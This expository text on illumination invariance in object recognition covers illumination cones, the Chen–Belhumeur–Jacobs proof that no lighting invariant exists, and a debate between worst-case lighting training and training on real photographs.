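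For convex matte objects under distant lamps, the cone has as many dimensions as the object has distinct surface directions. The corner of a box has three, and a ball has about as many as there are pixels. A flat sign has one, so all its pictures are brighter or darker copies of each other. Two signs with different patterns then share only the black picture, and dividing each photo by its total brightness removes the effect of the light completely. A model that reads signs could therefore be unaffected by changes in a distant lamp without losing accuracy, as long as no shadows are cast on the sign.

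Two different objects with several faces can produce the same image under different lighting, even without cast shadows. For example, one object may have two faces that meet at a right angle, with albedos of 0.6 and 0.3. If the lamp gives the lighter face half as much light as the darker one, both faces look the same grey. An evenly painted corner looks identical when the lamp stands at 45 degrees between its faces. No classifier can label this image correctly for both objects, so if the lighting set includes both lamp positions, worst-case training must fail on one of the objects.

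How often real objects coincide like this depends on the size of their cones. Belhumeur and Kriegman conjecture that the cones are flat, with most of their volume close to a few dimensions. They measured a box corner and a tennis ball, and the eigenvalues, which show how far the cone extends in each successive direction, fell by a factor of at least 100 within the first fifteen. Matte skin blurs light so that nine numbers can describe a face's shading, which also suggests that the cones are flat. If cones are small and don't touch, recognition is possible in principle even in extreme light. In *From Few to Many*, Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman built a face recogniser on this idea.

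The cone also gives a lighting set that satisfies the guarantee by construction, because it covers all distant lighting. For many convex matte objects, three photographs without shadows, taken under three unknown lamp directions, are enough to compute every picture that distant lamps could produce. However, the set includes lamps almost behind the object, which makes the bound loose.

### Why nothing can ignore all light and still tell objects apart

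*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, defines an illumination invariant as a function of the image that gives the same value for an object under every light. It proves that if matte objects can have any shape and paint, such a function gives the same value for all images, so it can't distinguish anything.

The key step is to show that any two images could be photographs of one object under two different lamps. Call the images $I$ and $J$, the lamps $\vec s$ and $\vec l$ (arrows whose lengths give their strength), the albedo $\rho$ and the unit surface normal $\vec n$. The unknown object must satisfy, at every pixel,

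$$I=\rho\,(\vec s\cdot\vec n),\qquad J=\rho\,(\vec l\cdot\vec n)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $\vec l\cdot\vec n$ and the second by $\vec s\cdot\vec n$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so the albedo drops out:

$$(I\,\vec l-J\,\vec s)\cdot\vec n=0$$

This is an equation for the shape alone. It is easiest to solve when one lamp, $\vec s$, shines horizontally from the right, the other, $\vec l$, shines from the camera, and both have strength 1. If $f(x,y)$ is the height of the surface towards the camera, the equation becomes

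$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=-\frac{I}{J}$$

Where the first picture has brightness 0.3 and the second 0.6, the surface falls to the right with a slope of one half. Adding up the slopes along each row gives the height, and the original equations then give the albedo, which is about 0.67 at this pixel. If any albedo comes out above 1, stronger lamps bring it down. The surface falls to the right everywhere, so no part of it blocks the lamp on the right and casts a shadow that would spoil the calculation. Chen and colleagues show that the construction also works for nearly every other pair of distant lamps.

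Given a picture of a cat and a picture of a teapot, the construction produces a painted relief that looks like the cat picture when lit from the side and like the teapot picture when lit from the front. A function that is invariant to lighting must give the relief the same value under both lights, so it must give the two pictures the same value. The same holds for every pair of pictures, so the function is constant.

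The proof assumes smooth images with no completely black pixels, matte surfaces and distant point lamps. It first ignores light that bounces between parts of the object. Each bounce scales that light by the albedo, so it becomes negligible for a very dark object under a very strong lamp, and the result extends to every invariant that varies continuously with the image. The proof needs only one connected surface, which is less artificial than the separate floating patches allowed in Moses and Ullman's earlier result.

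The theorem rules out certainty about all conceivable objects, but a recogniser only needs to be right about the objects that exist. Chen and colleagues looked for a measurement that changes in light rarely affect, and chose the direction in which brightness rises fastest at each pixel. On a flat painted surface, this direction follows the change in the paint wherever the lamp is. On an evenly painted cylinder, such as a mug, it always runs around the curve, though it may reverse when the lamp moves. They measured how much the direction varies in 1,280 photographs of 20 objects, each lit by 64 flashes in turn, and used the resulting probabilities to compare faces.

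The method was tested on photos of ten people under 45 lamp positions, with one frontally lit photo of each person as reference. It made no errors until the lamp was more than 50 degrees off the camera's axis. Beyond that, it misidentified 1.4 per cent of the photos, while comparing pixel values directly misidentified 65 per cent. Ten people is a very small sample, but the probabilities came from household objects, not faces, so the regularity seems fairly general.

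If recognizing objects regardless of light depends on knowing which objects and which lights are common, a network has to learn this from examples. An optimizer that can choose any light in the set can then skew training towards combinations of object and light that rarely occur.

### The argument between the two approaches

The case for worst-case training is strongest when nobody knows the light in which the system will work. A company that sells one sign reader in fifty countries can't say how many of the signs it reads will be shaded by trees, and that number changes with the season. Average accuracy can also hide a recurring failure. A lamp post's shadow falls on the same sign every sunny morning, and every car with the same software misreads that sign. An attacker with a piece of cardboard can make hard shadows more frequent by casting them on the sign at will.

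If this position is right, a model trained on worst-case light should lose less accuracy than other models when the mix of light changes, provided the new mix stays within the set. Its error rates should vary less across conditions, as model B's do (8 to 20 per cent, against 5 to 60 for model A). It should also do better on the single hardest real photograph of each scene. It could do slightly worse than other models under the training mix without contradicting the position.

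The opposing view is that training on varied real photographs prepares a model better for natural light. Photographs taken at all hours in the places where the model will be used already contain photon noise, glare, flicker and blue shade, so nobody has to write formulas for them. They also show which objects appear in which light, and recognition depends on those statistics. A generator can supply only what it has learned. If this view is right, training on real photographs should give better results on ordinary test photographs, and searching a synthetic set for the worst light should add little to drawing from it at random. The gap between real and synthetic training should be widest at night, when synthetic light leaves out the most.

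Rare lighting is also rare in real photographs. If one sign in 10,000 carries a shadow of a particular harmful shape, a training set of 39,000 pictures contains about four examples. The second position therefore predicts failures on the cases that a search finds easily, and adding photographs reduces these failures slowly.

The measurements on real photographs mostly match the second set of predictions. Training on real pictures worked best indoors and on night street scenes, and the search added almost nothing indoors. But the indoor test used the same lights as the training photographs, so it resembled model A's open road more than the avenue of trees. Tests in which the mix of light changes are more relevant to the first position, but their results conflict. In two similar tests on the brightness of road signs, gradient search was clearly the best method in one and the worst of the generator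 methods in the other.

A trainer can also combine worst-case training with real photographs by photographing each scene under many lights and, at every step, training on the photograph with the highest loss. This method uses no generator, so the search can't exploit a generator's mistakes. With 25 pictures per scene, the search is also exact, because the trainer can try them all. The guarantee then holds without an approximation term, but only for the lights used in the photographs.
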